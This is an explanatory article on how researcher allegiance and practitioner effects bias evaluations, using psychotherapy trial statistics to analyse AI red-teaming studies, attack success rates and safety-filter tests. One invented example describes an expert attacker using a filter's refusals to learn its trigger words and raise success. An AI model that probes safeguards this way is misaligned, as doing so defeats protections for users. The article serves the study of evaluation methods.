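# Researcher Allegiance and Practitioner Effects in Evaluations of AI Alignment and Red-Teaming Methods

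## What researcher allegiance and practitioner effects are

Researcher allegiance and practitioner effects are two ways the people behind a study can shape its result. Both ideas come from research on psychotherapy, where some therapists get better results than others with the same treatment, and researchers who compare treatments often find that the one they prefer performs better. Tests of AI safety methods similarly depend on people. Someone has to attack the AI system, someone has to decide whether its answers were harmful, and the researchers who plan the test have sometimes invented the method themselves. Both the method and the people may contribute to a good score, and the score alone does not show how much each contributed.

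The *technique* is the method being evaluated. It may be a way of training a model, a filter that blocks dangerous answers, or a procedure for finding a model's faults.

### How people measure AI safety

Much safety testing takes the form of red-teaming. The name comes from American war games, in which "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams". Computer security specialists borrowed it for the practice of breaking into a system as an attacker would. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025), AI red-teaming involves learning what a model is not supposed to do, then trying one prompting strategy after another to make it do that. A *red-teamer* is a person or AI agent who tries to make a model misbehave in order to find its faults, and the *target model* is the model being tested.

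Software now carries out much of the attacking in red-teaming. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, of which 190 were automated. People still influence the automated ones because they write the attacking agent's instructions, which affect how often the agent succeeds.

Human judgement also enters earlier, when developers train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rate highly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, warns that human error and bias limit what this method can achieve.

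Evaluations also differ in who runs them. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes a spectrum of independence, from developers testing their own models in-house, to contractors they pay, to independent outsiders. Developers commonly publish their pre-release results in a document called a system card. When Anthropic released its Fable model in 2026, for instance, SC Media reported the company's own figures for automated attacks on the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model.

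Those percentages are *attack success rates*, the share of attempts that a rater or automatic check counts as having made the target model misbehave. The definition doesn't specify what counts as one attempt, which can greatly affect the result. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published comparison in which a new attack method scored 89% and an established rival 31%. The new method's inventors had generated 392 answers to each harmful request and submitted the most promising one for judging, while the rival method got a single answer. An attack that works once in a hundred tries has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the two percentages measured different things.

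### Three roles, often the same people

Every such test involves three jobs. The *researcher* designs the study, deciding which techniques to compare, who does the attacking, and what counts as harm. The *practitioner* carries out part of the evaluation, either as a red-teamer or by setting up and running the tests. The *rater*, a person or an AI model, judges whether an answer is harmful or which of two answers is better. Raters are technically practitioners too, but they have a separate name here because scoring and attacking go wrong in different ways.

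In practice, the jobs of building, attacking and rating a model overlap. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) compared a plain language model with three versions that each used a safety technique. The researchers worked at Anthropic, which had built the models. They recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful output from the models. After each conversation, the crowdworkers rated their own success from 0 to 4, so the attacker was also the rater. Three other people later rated each of 1,000 conversations, and an AI model scored all the conversations for harmlessness.

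Ganguli and colleagues had trained that scoring model on the choices of the crowdworkers, who at each turn saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. They had then used the model to build two of the three safety techniques. The crowdworkers' judgements therefore influenced both the techniques and one of the measures used to compare them.

The researchers strengthened the study by assigning crowdworkers to models at random and not telling them which model they faced. Psychotherapy researchers cannot blind therapists in this way because, as *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* points out, a therapist always knows which therapy she is giving.

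### A useless filter that looks effective

A *practitioner effect* is the difference in measured results when different people use the same technique. *Researcher allegiance* is a researcher's prior preference for one of the techniques being compared, whether from authorship, training, employment or belief. Either can make an evaluation misleading.

Suppose a company writes a filter to block dangerous answers, but the filter has no effect. Following a suggestion from CSET, the company tests the model both with and without the filter. It has two red-teamers, an expert and a beginner. The expert gets a harmful answer in 40% of attempts and the beginner in 20%, whether the filter is on or off.

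| Attack success rate | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 40% | 40% |
| Beginner | 20% | 20% |

The expert happens to test the model with the filter off, and the beginner, who joined the company the week the filter was ready, tests it with the filter on. The company sees the result fall from 40% to 20% and concludes that its filter halves the risk, but the entire drop is a practitioner effect.

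Giving both jobs to the expert removes that error, but the scoring can introduce another. Suppose the filter's inventor rates the answers. With the filter off, the expert's 100 attempts produce 30 plainly harmful answers and 20 borderline ones, such as vague instructions with a warning attached. The counts are the same with the filter on. A rater with no stake in the result might count half of the borderline answers in each set as harmful and report 40% for both. The inventor knows which answers passed through the filter and expects it to have helped. She counts 15 of the borderline answers from the unfiltered model as harmful but only 5 from the filtered one, and reports 45% against 35%.

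*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies), describes allegiance as an ordinary human tendency to believe in one's own ideas and practices, and advises against reading it as a deliberate attempt to skew results.

The ten-point gap in her figures is *allegiance bias*, the part of a measured difference between techniques that researcher allegiance causes. We can identify it here only because the example stipulates that the filter does nothing. In a real study, the technique the inventor favours might win because it is better, and that might be why she favours it. Zimmerman and Marcus (2024), in *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?*, therefore distinguish the bias from the allegiance association, which is the tendency of preferred treatments to win. They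 describe the association as robust and its cause as unclear. Berman and Reich (2010), in *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research*, also urged researchers to distinguish a potential confound from a proved cause. A confound is something that varies along with the technique, so its effect can be mistaken for the technique's.

A *neutral team*, one with no stake in any of the techniques compared, would take the inventor's preference out of the scoring, but would not by itself prevent the mix-up between expert and beginner. The two problems can also compound each other, because the inventor may choose which red-teamer tests her filter. Falkenström, Markowitz and colleagues (2013), in *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?*, raise this possibility for psychotherapy, where researchers may select therapists who share their preference. They therefore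 distinguish the researcher's allegiance from the therapist's. Some psychotherapy papers, however, use "allegiance" alone to mean the therapist's own belief in a treatment.

### Nested and crossed designs

The company's mix-up came from a *nested design*, in which each practitioner works with only one technique. The company filled in only two cells of the table, the expert without the filter and the beginner with it, so nobody could tell whether the filter or the attacker had made the difference. In a *crossed design*, every practitioner works with every technique. With all four cells filled, the average is 30% in both columns, and the gap between the expert and the beginner is visible.

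Both designs are common in psychotherapy. *Orthogonal Factorial Designs for Trials of Therapist‐Delivered Interventions* (Walwyn, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each from Sheffield, England. In the PRaCTICED trial, 510 patients received either counselling for depression or cognitive behavioural therapy, and a separate group of therapists delivered each treatment, with 50 therapists in total. In the Second Sheffield Psychotherapy Project, five therapists each delivered both therapies being compared. Having many therapists for each treatment, as in PRaCTICED, makes it less likely that one gifted therapist decides the result, but one group may still be better than the other.

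Researchers still have reasons to choose the nested design. *Cost-efficient designs for three-arm trials with treatment delivered by health professionals* points out that therapists who know only one treatment cannot mix in elements of the other, and that training them costs less. Falkenström and colleagues stress that therapists in a crossed design, who deliver both treatments, may believe in only one of them, and that patients may notice. Similarly, a red-teamer who admires the filter could attack it with less effort.

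A crossed design can also reveal an *interaction*, the extent to which some practitioners do better with one technique and others with another. Averages can hide this. Suppose that in the invented case the filter blocks the beginner's stock tricks, and her success rate falls from 20% to 10%. But its refusals reveal which words trigger it, and the expert uses that information to raise the expert success rate from 40% to 50%. The average is 30% with or without the filter, even though the filter affected both attackers. A company worried about casual misuse would want this filter, while one worried about skilled attackers would be better off without it.

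Researchers often measure a practitioner effect by the *variance share*, the percentage of all variation in the scores that is associated with one factor, such as the practitioner. In the four cells of the original table, the practitioner accounts for all of the variation because the two columns are identical. In the single attempts behind those cells, each of which either succeeds or fails, the practitioner's share drops to about 5%. This is because the same expert succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, and that variation is much larger than the difference between the two people. A variance share can therefore seem negligible even when an expert succeeds twice as often as a beginner.

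Psychotherapy studies report shares of about this size, though on different outcome scales. In *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, the variance between therapists was 2.117 out of a total of 36.758, or 5.8%. *The Role of Practitioner Resilience and Mindfulness in Effective Practice* gives 5–8% as the usual range, but notes that some researchers put the effect close to zero. The share can depend on the technique. In *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression*, therapists accounted for 16% of the variance in clinicians' ratings of depression under psychodynamic therapy and 2% under cognitive behavioural therapy.

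### Why psychotherapy, and where the comparison fails

Unlike a pill, a therapy exists only when someone delivers it. Its manual lists what the therapist must do, may do and must not do, and the rest is up to the therapist. Walwyn and colleagues cite an old definition by the psychologist Donald Kiesler, which places psychotherapy "somewhere in the therapist and his behavior". Red-teaming also combines written instructions with a person who interprets them, and these people differ widely. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, they ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals and security specialists. Berman and Reich also observe that psychotherapy investigators frequently hold strong allegiances to particular therapies. Anthropic is in a similar position when it tests its own safeguards.

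The comparison with psychotherapy is limited partly because AI models can be copied exactly. Therapy changes a patient, so a second therapist cannot treat the same patient from the same starting point, but a developer can give a hundred red-teamers identical copies of a model to attack. This should make crossed designs far easier in AI safety than in psychotherapy if red-teamers can get access to the model, which is not always possible. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate that model, and that professional testers could not readily tell whether they were getting it or a weaker one under the same name.

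The other limit is that a therapist tries to help the patient, while a red-teamer tries to defeat the system. Skill therefore makes a therapy look better but a safety filter look worse. A tired or inexperienced red-teamer makes the filter look safer than it is, and readers cannot tell this from the low attack success rate because, as CSET notes, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does. If the technique under test is an attack method, however, a skilled practitioner makes it look better, as in therapy.

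## How much therapists differ in psychotherapy

In 1974 David Ricks compared two therapists who had treated emotionally disturbed adolescents. Four of the first therapist's 15 patients (27%) developed schizophrenia as adults, compared with 11 of the second's 13 (85%). The adolescents called the first therapist "supershrink". *A systematic review of therapist effects* (Johns, Barkham and colleagues, 2019) traces research on therapist effects, which are practitioner effects among therapists, back to this comparison.

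Ricks found an enormous gap between two therapists, but two people are too few to show how much therapists differ in general. The second therapist had become depressed and had little energy for the most disturbed cases.

### Estimating a therapist effect

Suppose that a hundred therapists are equally good and each treats ten patients. Their average results will still differ, because some of them will happen to get patients who recover easily. Researchers therefore want to know how much more the averages differ than luck would produce. The usual tool is a multilevel model, a statistical model that treats patients as grouped by therapist. In the version that Kim, Wampold and Bolt (2006), in *Therapist effects in psychotherapy*, used, a patient's score at the end of treatment is a sum of five terms:

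final score = overall average + effect of the starting score + effect of the treatment + *u* + *e*

The term *u* is the amount by which a therapist's patients, as a group, end up better or worse than the first three terms predict. The term *e* is whatever remains for the individual patient. If τ² is the variance of *u* across therapists and σ² is the variance of *e* across patients, the therapists' variance share is τ² / (τ² + σ²). Statisticians call this ratio the intraclass correlation because it is also the correlation expected between two patients of the same therapist.

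Wampold and Brown (2005), in *Estimating Variability in Outcomes Attributable to Therapists*, analyzed questionnaire scores for 6,146 patients of 581 therapists in the network of an American managed care company. Using only each patient's last score, they estimated a variance of 24.53 between therapists and 288.59 between patients of the same therapist, so the therapists' share was 24.53 / 313.12, or 7.8%. But patients were not randomly assigned, and some therapists saw sicker people than others. Adjusting for each patient's first score reduced the two variances to 8.47 and 149.76 and the therapists' share to 5.4%. About two thirds of the apparent variance between therapists had come from differences in how ill their patients were at the start.

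Kim and colleagues also fitted a model in which the effect of the patient's starting score varies between therapists. This allows for a therapist who does as well as others with mild cases but much better with severe ones. The therapists' share then depends on how severe the patient's case is, and researchers usually quote it for a patient of average severity.

### Fixed and random therapists

In these models therapists are a *random* factor, meaning the researcher treats the study's therapists as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. If therapists are instead a *fixed* factor, the researcher estimates a separate constant for each therapist and compares those particular people.

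The choice between a fixed and a random analysis determines which therapists the conclusions cover. A fixed analysis of a trial with eight therapists supports conclusions only about those eight. It has more statistical power to detect a difference between treatments, but it gives no grounds for expecting the same difference with other therapists. A random analysis supports conclusions about other therapists, with more uncertainty. Although trials rarely draw their therapists at random, Kim and colleagues accept the random model, provided that the conclusions extend only to therapists similar to those in the trial. A company could use a fixed analysis to learn how its own five red-teamers perform, but it needs a random one to estimate how a filter will perform against attackers who weren't in the test.

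Fixed-effect analyses can also exaggerate therapists' share of the variation in outcomes. When each therapist has only a few patients, their average outcomes differ considerably by chance, and the simplest fixed-effect calculations count that chance variation as a real difference between therapists.

Many researchers have left therapists out of the analysis. Johns and colleagues cite a 1978 review of 33 studies, of which 21 ignored differences between therapists and only one treated therapists as a random sample. A difference between two groups of therapists then looks like a treatment effect, as in the example of the useless filter. Crits-Christoph and Mintz (1991) showed with computer simulations that this omission can considerably bias the comparison, so that researchers too often report a difference between treatments where none exists. They found that the great majority of investigators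 were still ignoring the problem.

### What the reviews found

In 1991, Paul Crits-Christoph and colleagues published the first quantitative summary of differences between therapists. Across 27 treatment groups from 15 studies, therapists accounted for an average of 8.6% of the variation in patients' outcomes, with a range from 0% to 48%. The differences were smaller where therapists followed a manual and where they were more experienced.

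In 2013, Scott Baldwin and Zac Imel reviewed many more studies, including 46 that treated therapists as a random effect. Johns and colleagues then reviewed 20 studies from 2012 to 2016, in which therapists' share of the variation in outcomes ranged from 0.2% to 29%. Both reviews found an overall average of 5%, but their findings conflict on where therapists differ more.

| Review | Controlled trials | Routine practice | All studies | Range |
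|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldwin and Imel (2013) | 3% (29 studies) | 7% (17 studies) | 5% | 0–55% |
| Johns and colleagues | 8.2% (3 studies) | 5% (17 studies) | 5% | 0.2–29% |

Trials select, train and supervise their therapists and give them a manual, which should make the therapists more alike and reduce their share of the variation in outcomes. But trials also select their patients, and Wampold and Brown point out that when patients resemble one another, the total variation shrinks, so the same difference between therapists becomes a larger share of it.

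The 3% figure for trials is more trustworthy than the 8.2% figure because it comes from 29 studies, while the 8.2% comes from three, whose individual results ranged from 1% to 29%. Johns and colleagues also included only studies that had examining therapist effects as a central aim, and researchers may be more likely to write such a paper once they have noticed that their therapists differ.

Few of the individual estimates are precise. The median study in Baldwin and Imel's set had nine therapists, whereas methodologists quoted by Johns and colleagues recommend at least 50 and preferably 100. Some of the spread from 0% to 55% is therefore noise, but some is probably real. In one data set that Johns and colleagues describe, therapists accounted for 2% of the variance among patients who had two sessions and 40% among those who had twenty or more. A Dutch depression trial provides weaker evidence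 that manuals make therapists more alike. In *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression*, therapists accounted for 10–16% of the variance under psychodynamic therapy and 2–6% under cognitive behavioural therapy, depending on the outcome measure, and the difference was statistically significant on only one of the three measures. The two groups of therapists also differed in profession, as all 24 who gave cognitive behavioural therapy were psychologists, while 23 of the 35 who gave psychodynamic therapy were psychiatrists or psychiatry residents.

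### What 5% means for patients

If therapists account for 5% of the variance in patients' outcomes, they differ more than that figure suggests, partly because variance is measured in squared units. The standard deviation between therapists is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22, times the standard deviation of patients' outcomes. If outcomes follow a bell curve and half of all patients recover, about 61% of patients recover with therapists in the best quarter and about 39% with those in the worst quarter.

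That calculation assumes that we know who the best therapists are. Wampold and Brown tested whether past results identify them. They split each therapist's patients into an earlier and a later half, ranked the therapists by the earlier half and compared how the later patients fared. Among the 73 therapists with at least 18 patients, 35% of the top quarter's later patients improved reliably (by more than measurement error would explain), compared with 22% of the bottom quarter's. The average improvement was 0.47 standard deviations for the top quarter and 0.20 for the bottom. Some therapists were ranked on as few as nine patients, so some of the top quarter had been lucky, and the true gap between the best and worst quarters must be wider than this.

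Other researchers have reported larger gaps. A 2012 British study by David Saxon and Michael Barkham found recovery rates of 77% for the patients of above-average therapists and 46% for those of below-average ones.

In Wampold and Brown's data, therapists' age, sex, professional degree and years of experience explained almost none of the variation between them. *Therapist Effects* (Anderson, Ogles and colleagues, 2009) tested therapists' skill instead. In the study, 25 therapists at a university counselling centre watched short videos of actors playing difficult patients, such as an angry one who insisted that the therapist could not help. The therapists recorded their replies, and two clinicians who did not know who was speaking rated them for qualities such as warmth, empathy and persuasiveness. These ratings were related to how well the therapists' real patients had done, but the therapists'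 own reports of their social skills were not. Because the therapists took the test after most of the treatment sessions, the study does not show that the test could identify good therapists in advance.

### Therapists compared with treatments

Researchers often compare therapist effects with the effect of the treatment itself. Wampold and Brown, citing a 2001 book by Wampold, say that the type of treatment accounts for "at most 1% or 2%" of the variance in outcomes. That figure covers the difference between one therapy and another. The difference between therapy and no therapy accounts for much more, about 13% by the estimate that Kim and colleagues quote. The relative size of therapist effects therefore depends on which of these treatment comparisons the researcher uses.

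Researchers who consider cognitive behavioural therapy superior to other therapies dispute the low figure and can cite meta-analyses that found the therapy more effective. Their opponents reply that the advantage is small and usually not statistically significant, is limited to the symptoms the therapy targets, or comes from badly designed studies.

Some individual trials have found far larger differences. Wampold, Mondin and colleagues (1997) cite a comparison of two marital therapies in which 3% of the couples who received insight-oriented therapy were divorced four years later, compared with 38% of those who received behavioural therapy. If the two groups were equal in size, the type of therapy accounted for roughly 19% of the variance in divorce. Neil Jacobson objected that the insight-oriented therapists had been freer to use general clinical skills that the behavioural manual did not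 mention. On this view, much of the apparent treatment effect came from how the therapists had practised.

Kim and colleagues would put the figure for treatments even lower. Most trials leave therapists out of the analysis, so their estimates of treatment effects include some of the variation between therapists. Researchers also dispute the figure for therapists, most sharply over a single trial.

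### Two answers from one depression trial

The US National Institute of Mental Health sponsored a large trial that compared treatments for depression, including cognitive behavioural therapy and interpersonal therapy, which focuses on a patient's relationships. Therapists were nested within treatments, with eight giving cognitive behavioural therapy and nine others giving interpersonal therapy. All were experienced, and the organisers trained and monitored them. The first results, published in 1989, showed that the two therapies were about equally effective.

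In 2006 two teams reanalysed the trial to estimate how much outcomes depended on the therapist. Kim and colleagues concluded that therapists accounted for about 8% of the variance in outcomes and that the choice between the two therapies accounted for none. Irene Elkin, who had coordinated the original trial, and three colleagues reported virtually no significant therapist effects.

Both teams used multilevel models with therapists as a random factor, so the distinction between fixed and random factors does not explain their disagreement. Kim and colleagues modelled two levels, patients and therapists, and analysed each patient's score at the end of treatment, adjusted for the score at the start. Elkin's team included a third level, the repeated measurements taken from each patient during treatment. They fitted an improvement curve for each patient, beginning at the patient's first score,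 and tested whether the curves were steeper for some therapists than for others. They suspected that earlier researchers had found therapist effects partly because they had left out this third level.

Anderson and colleagues attribute the different results in part to how the model was estimated and how outliers were handled. Elkin's team had seen hints that a few therapists were unusually good or bad. With 17 therapists, one or two such therapists can produce most of the estimated variance, and the result then depends on whether the analyst includes them. Even in a large trial of treatments for alcohol problems, a single outlier among 54 therapists was the main source of a significant therapist effect.

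The two sets of results were also closer than the conclusions suggest. Kim and colleagues used their simpler model to estimate the effect on four outcome measures, both in the 86 patients who completed treatment and in all 119 assigned to the two therapies. The eight estimates ranged from about 1% to 10%, and only one was statistically significant. Kim and colleagues gave weight to the size of the estimates, while Elkin's team stressed the lack of significance. With 4 to 11 patients per therapist, a real effect of 8% could easily fail to reach significance, and estimates of a few per cent could easily arise when the real effect was zero.

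Lutz, Leon and colleagues (2007), in *Therapist Effects in Outpatient Psychotherapy*, applied a three-level model much like Elkin's to a larger dataset of 1,198 patients and 60 therapists in routine practice. Therapists accounted for 8% of the total variance in scores, which includes each patient's variation from session to session, and 17% of the variance in how fast patients improved. Lutz and colleagues consider the second figure the better measure of a therapist's effect. Patients of the top therapist improved about four times as fast as those of the bottom one, and the effect remained when the extreme therapists were excluded. Patients were not randomly assigned to therapists, so differences in caseload that the model did not capture may account for part of the effect. Still, using a three-level model clearly does not eliminate therapist effects, and the depression trial most likely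 found none because it had too few therapists and patients.

The reanalysis also covered the 33 most severely depressed patients, for whom Elkin and others had reported in 1995 that interpersonal therapy tended to work better. When Kim and colleagues ignored the therapists, the type of therapy accounted for 6% of the variance in this group, just short of statistical significance. When they included the therapists, the therapists accounted for 12% and the type of therapy for none. The 12% was far from significant, and many analysts would have dropped therapists from the model for that reason. Crits-Christoph and Mintz had warned against doing so, because differences between therapists can distort a comparison of treatments even when they are too small for the study to detect. The reanalysis showed that the trial gave no good evidence of a difference between the two therapies in severe depression,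 but with 33 patients spread over 15 therapists, it could not show that they work equally well.

### Whether therapists do better with one therapy than another

A therapist effect of 5% describes how much therapists differ in their patients' average outcomes. Therapists might also differ in which therapy they deliver best, but a nested trial cannot detect this interaction because each therapist delivers only one therapy. Wampold and Brown found weak evidence of a similar interaction among 15 therapists who had treated some patients who took psychiatric medication and some who did not. The patients of the better therapists seemed to gain more from the medication, but the sample was small and the interaction was not significant.

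In *Are Some Therapists More Effective When They Deliver One Type of Therapy*, Coyne, Constantino and colleagues (2026) pooled the original patient records from five trials that compared cognitive behavioural therapy with psychodynamic therapy for depression. In each trial, at least some therapists had delivered both. Of the 119 therapists, 42 had used both therapies, and 30 had treated at least two patients with each. The trials had randomly assigned these 30 therapists' 492 patients to one therapy or the other. Coyne and colleagues converted scores on the different depression scales to standard deviation units and fitted a multilevel model in which the difference between the two therapies could vary by therapist.

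The therapies did about equally well on average, with a non-significant difference of 0.08 standard deviations. Therapists accounted for 4.8% of the variance in outcomes, close to the usual figure. But the difference between the therapies varied significantly between therapists. Sixteen of the 30 therapists had similar results with both therapies, with a predicted difference below 0.2. The difference was between 0.21 and 0.46 for 11 therapists and between 0.51 and 0.65 for the other three. Eleven of the 14 therapists with a difference of at least 0.2 did better with cognitive behavioural therapy.

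These predictions probably understate how much therapists vary, because each therapist's figure comes from few patients and the method therefore pulls it towards the average. The model's direct estimate of the variance between therapists was 0.28, a standard deviation of 0.53. With that much variation, well over half of therapists would have a difference of 0.2 or more. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval for the variance of 0.07 to 0.86.

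An interaction of this size could decide the result of a small trial. The three therapists with the largest differences all did better with cognitive behavioural therapy, and a trial that happened to employ only them would probably show it to be clearly superior. Another three did at least 0.2 better with psychodynamic therapy, and a trial staffed by them would favour that treatment instead. This could happen even if both trials used a crossed design and assigned patients perfectly at random. Coyne and colleagues note that crossed designs make it possible to separate therapist effects from the effect of the treatment, but do not remove them, as many researchers believe.

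The evidence for the interaction is limited. More than half of the therapists came from one trial, in which graduate students delivered the therapy, and one research team conducted three of the five trials. About 30% of the patients had no score at the end of treatment. None of the trials reported assigning patients to individual therapists at random, so a therapist's cognitive behavioural patients may have been easier to treat than the same therapist's psychodynamic ones. In three of the trials, nobody formally rated whether the therapists delivered the therapy as intended.

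Coyne and colleagues could not explain why some therapists did better with one therapy, because the trials had not collected comparable information about the therapists. They suggest that therapists may get better results with the approach they prefer.

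## How researchers' preferences track results in psychotherapy

Therapists deliver the treatments in a trial, but researchers decide which treatments to compare, who will deliver them and how to measure success. Many researchers favour one of the treatments when they make these decisions. *Disclosure of researcher allegiance in meta-analyses and randomised controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and Evangelou, 2015) examined 1,198 randomised trials and found signs of researcher allegiance in 793, about two thirds. In 532 of these, trial authors had developed the therapy.

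Only 25 of the 793 papers mentioned researcher allegiance, and only one examined whether it had affected the results. By comparison, 563 named their funding sources.

### How researchers measure allegiance

Authors rarely declare a preference, so other researchers usually infer it from signs in the paper, a method called reprint analysis. Dragioti and colleagues used a six-point scale. A trial scored 5 if its authors had developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists, and 4 if they had only developed it. If they advocated a therapy they had not developed, the trial scored 3 when they trained or supervised the therapists and 2 when they did not. A trial scored 1 if its paper merely explained one therapy more fully than the other.

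Falkenström and colleagues used a similar scale from 0 to 3 and subtracted the score for one therapy from the score for the other, so a team equally keen on both would count as neutral. They counted it as a sign of strong allegiance if a paper cited published research in which the therapy beat another treatment. A researcher with no preference could therefore get the top score just by summarising the literature accurately.

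The six-point scale has a different fault. A trial also scores 2 if one therapy had better-trained or more experienced therapists, whatever the researchers believed. If that therapy does better, the result counts as evidence of an allegiance effect, even though the difference in therapists may have caused it. Independent raters tend to agree closely on the scores, but this shows only that they apply the rules in the same way.

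It is easier to establish whether a researcher developed a therapy than whether they favor it, but checking only for developers misses people who have built careers on a therapy they did not invent, such as the inventor's former students. Some reviewers therefore use a broader rule. *Psychological therapies for adolescents with borderline personality disorder (BPD) or BPD features*, a 2021 review of ten trials, counted a trial as high-risk if its authors included the therapy's developers or if its first author had trained in the therapy. Seven trials met that standard. But most therapists have trained in some therapy, and that training does not prove that a researcher thinks the therapy is superior.

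The remaining methods are to ask the researchers or their colleagues. Maddox and Berle (2024), in *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, doubt that either is reliable, because researchers may be unaware of their own bias or reluctant to admit it. A further problem is that colleagues who already know the published results may remember someone as a champion of cognitive therapy because that person's trials favoured it.

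Despite these faults, the choice of method seems to matter little. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, found about the same association between allegiance and results however researchers had measured allegiance. An error peculiar to one method is therefore unlikely to explain the association. But on every method, a researcher who came to prefer a therapy because the evidence supported it would still score as allegiant.

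### How strong the association is

*The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances* (Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues, 1999) reviewed 29 studies that compared treatments. It measured allegiance by reading the papers, asking colleagues who knew the researchers well, and asking the researchers themselves. Each measure correlated significantly with the results, and the three together explained 69% of the variance in outcomes, which is the best-known figure on researcher allegiance.

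The 69% for allegiance and the figure of about 5% for therapists can't be compared directly, because they are shares of different kinds of variation. The 69% is a share of the variation in study outcomes, where a study's outcome is the gap between the average results of its two treatments. The 5% is a share of the variation among individual patients, which is much larger because patients who receive the same treatment differ greatly in how well they do. Suppose that two therapies typically end up 0.3 standard deviations apart. The choice of therapy then accounts for about 2% of the variance among a trial's patients, and 69% of that is about 1.5%. In this example, allegiance matters less than the therapist, even though 69% is about fourteen times 5%.

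Later work also suggests that 69% is unusually high. Munder and colleagues pooled 30 meta-analyses, adjusting for trials that appeared in more than one, and found an average correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and outcome. That corresponds to about 7% of the variance between studies, whereas 69% corresponds to a correlation of 0.83. The 69% figure may be higher partly because it combined three imperfect measures, which are usually more accurate together than one alone. Chance could also have raised it, since it came from only 29 studies.

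The 30 meta-analyses agreed fairly well. Only about 29% of the variation among their estimates was beyond what chance would produce, and the association held for different treatments and groups of patients. However, according to *allegiance effects* (2016), a post on a blog about clinical philosophy, meta-analysts who believed in the allegiance effect were more likely to find it. Their belief may have influenced which trials they included or how they scored them, or they may have come to believe in the effect because they had found it. Sceptics' choices could equally have hidden a real association, so the finding does not show which group was closer to the truth.

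In their collection of 39 crossed trials, Falkenström and colleagues found that each additional point of relative allegiance was associated with a gap 0.10 standard deviations larger in favour of the preferred therapy (95% interval 0.05 to 0.15). This figure is more useful than a correlation for judging how far to discount a particular trial. By this estimate, a team with a strong preference for one therapy and none for the other would report a gap about 0.3 standard deviations larger than a neutral team would, which is as large as many of the differences psychotherapy trials are designed to detect.

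Those trials compared one therapy with another. In *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, Elena Dragioti and three colleagues examined whether allegiance is also associated with larger effects when a therapy is compared with a waiting list, usual care or a placebo. Within each of 30 meta-analyses, which together included 240 trials, they compared trials whose authors had some tie to the therapy, usually because they had developed it, with trials whose authors had none. They measured each therapy's benefit as an odds ratio, the odds of a good outcome with the therapy divided by the odds without it.

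The odds ratios were 1.31 times as large in the allegiant trials, with a 95% interval of 1.03 to 1.66. If 30% of patients recover without therapy and 46% recover with it in trials by researchers without an allegiance, a ratio of 1.31 implies that about 53% would recover with it in trials by allegiant researchers. When an author had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists, the ratio rose to 2.39, but this figure came from only six of the meta-analyses and its interval was 1.15 to 4.99. In 12 of the 30 meta-analyses, though, the allegiant trials found smaller effects, and for cognitive behavioural therapy, the most common treatment in the set, the ratio was 1.07 and not significant.

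Other reviews also conflict. According to Maddox and Berle, a 1995 reanalysis by Gaffan and colleagues found that allegiance predicted about half of the variation in results among trials of cognitive therapy for depression from before 1987, but had no strong association with results in more recent trials. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Tolin found that cognitive behavioural therapy remained superior to other therapies after an adjustment for allegiance. In 2020, Goldberg and Tucker reanalysed trials in which mindfulness-based treatments had seemed to outperform other established treatments, but the advantage disappeared in trials where allegiance was absent or balanced.

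In *Effects of psychological treatments on functioning in people with Schizophrenia*, a 2022 meta-analysis, the estimated effect depended more on researcher allegiance than on the usual signs of trial quality. Excluding 14 trials without blinding left an effect of 0.38 standard deviations, and excluding 27 with a high overall risk of bias left 0.44. Excluding the 34 trials with high researcher allegiance left only 0.21, with an interval that reached zero.

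The two newest reviews found little association between allegiance and results, though neither is strong evidence that there is none. Maddox and Berle examined 17 trials that compared cognitive processing therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), with another active condition. Allegiance did not predict the results, but most of the trials showed little or no allegiance, so there was little to compare. The 95% interval ran from −0.05 to 0.19, which includes a substantial effect.

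The other review is *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (2025), by Olivia Schünemann and colleagues. They analysed 50 studies that compared humanistic therapies, such as client-centred therapy, with other approaches. Allegiance made a statistically significant difference in two of five comparisons, and they concluded there was no clear evidence of an effect. Yet the estimates for symptoms are sizeable. At the end of treatment, humanistic therapy trailed by 0.32 standard deviations in studies with an allegiance against it and by 0.13 in the others. At follow-up the figures were 0.37 and 0.16. The gap between the two groups of studies was statistically significant only at follow-up, and barely so, but at both points it favoured the therapy the researchers preferred.

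### Whether researchers simply prefer what works

The obvious objection is that researchers prefer certain therapies because those therapies are better, which would also explain why their trials favour them. Psychotherapy researchers call this the true efficacy hypothesis.

The objection affects how one reads the whole literature. According to *Allegiance revisited* (Winter, 2010), apparent differences between therapies may almost disappear once researchers take allegiance into account. Readers who regard allegiance as a bias will think this adjustment removes an error, while those who accept the true efficacy hypothesis will think it removes a real difference and will trust the unadjusted results more.

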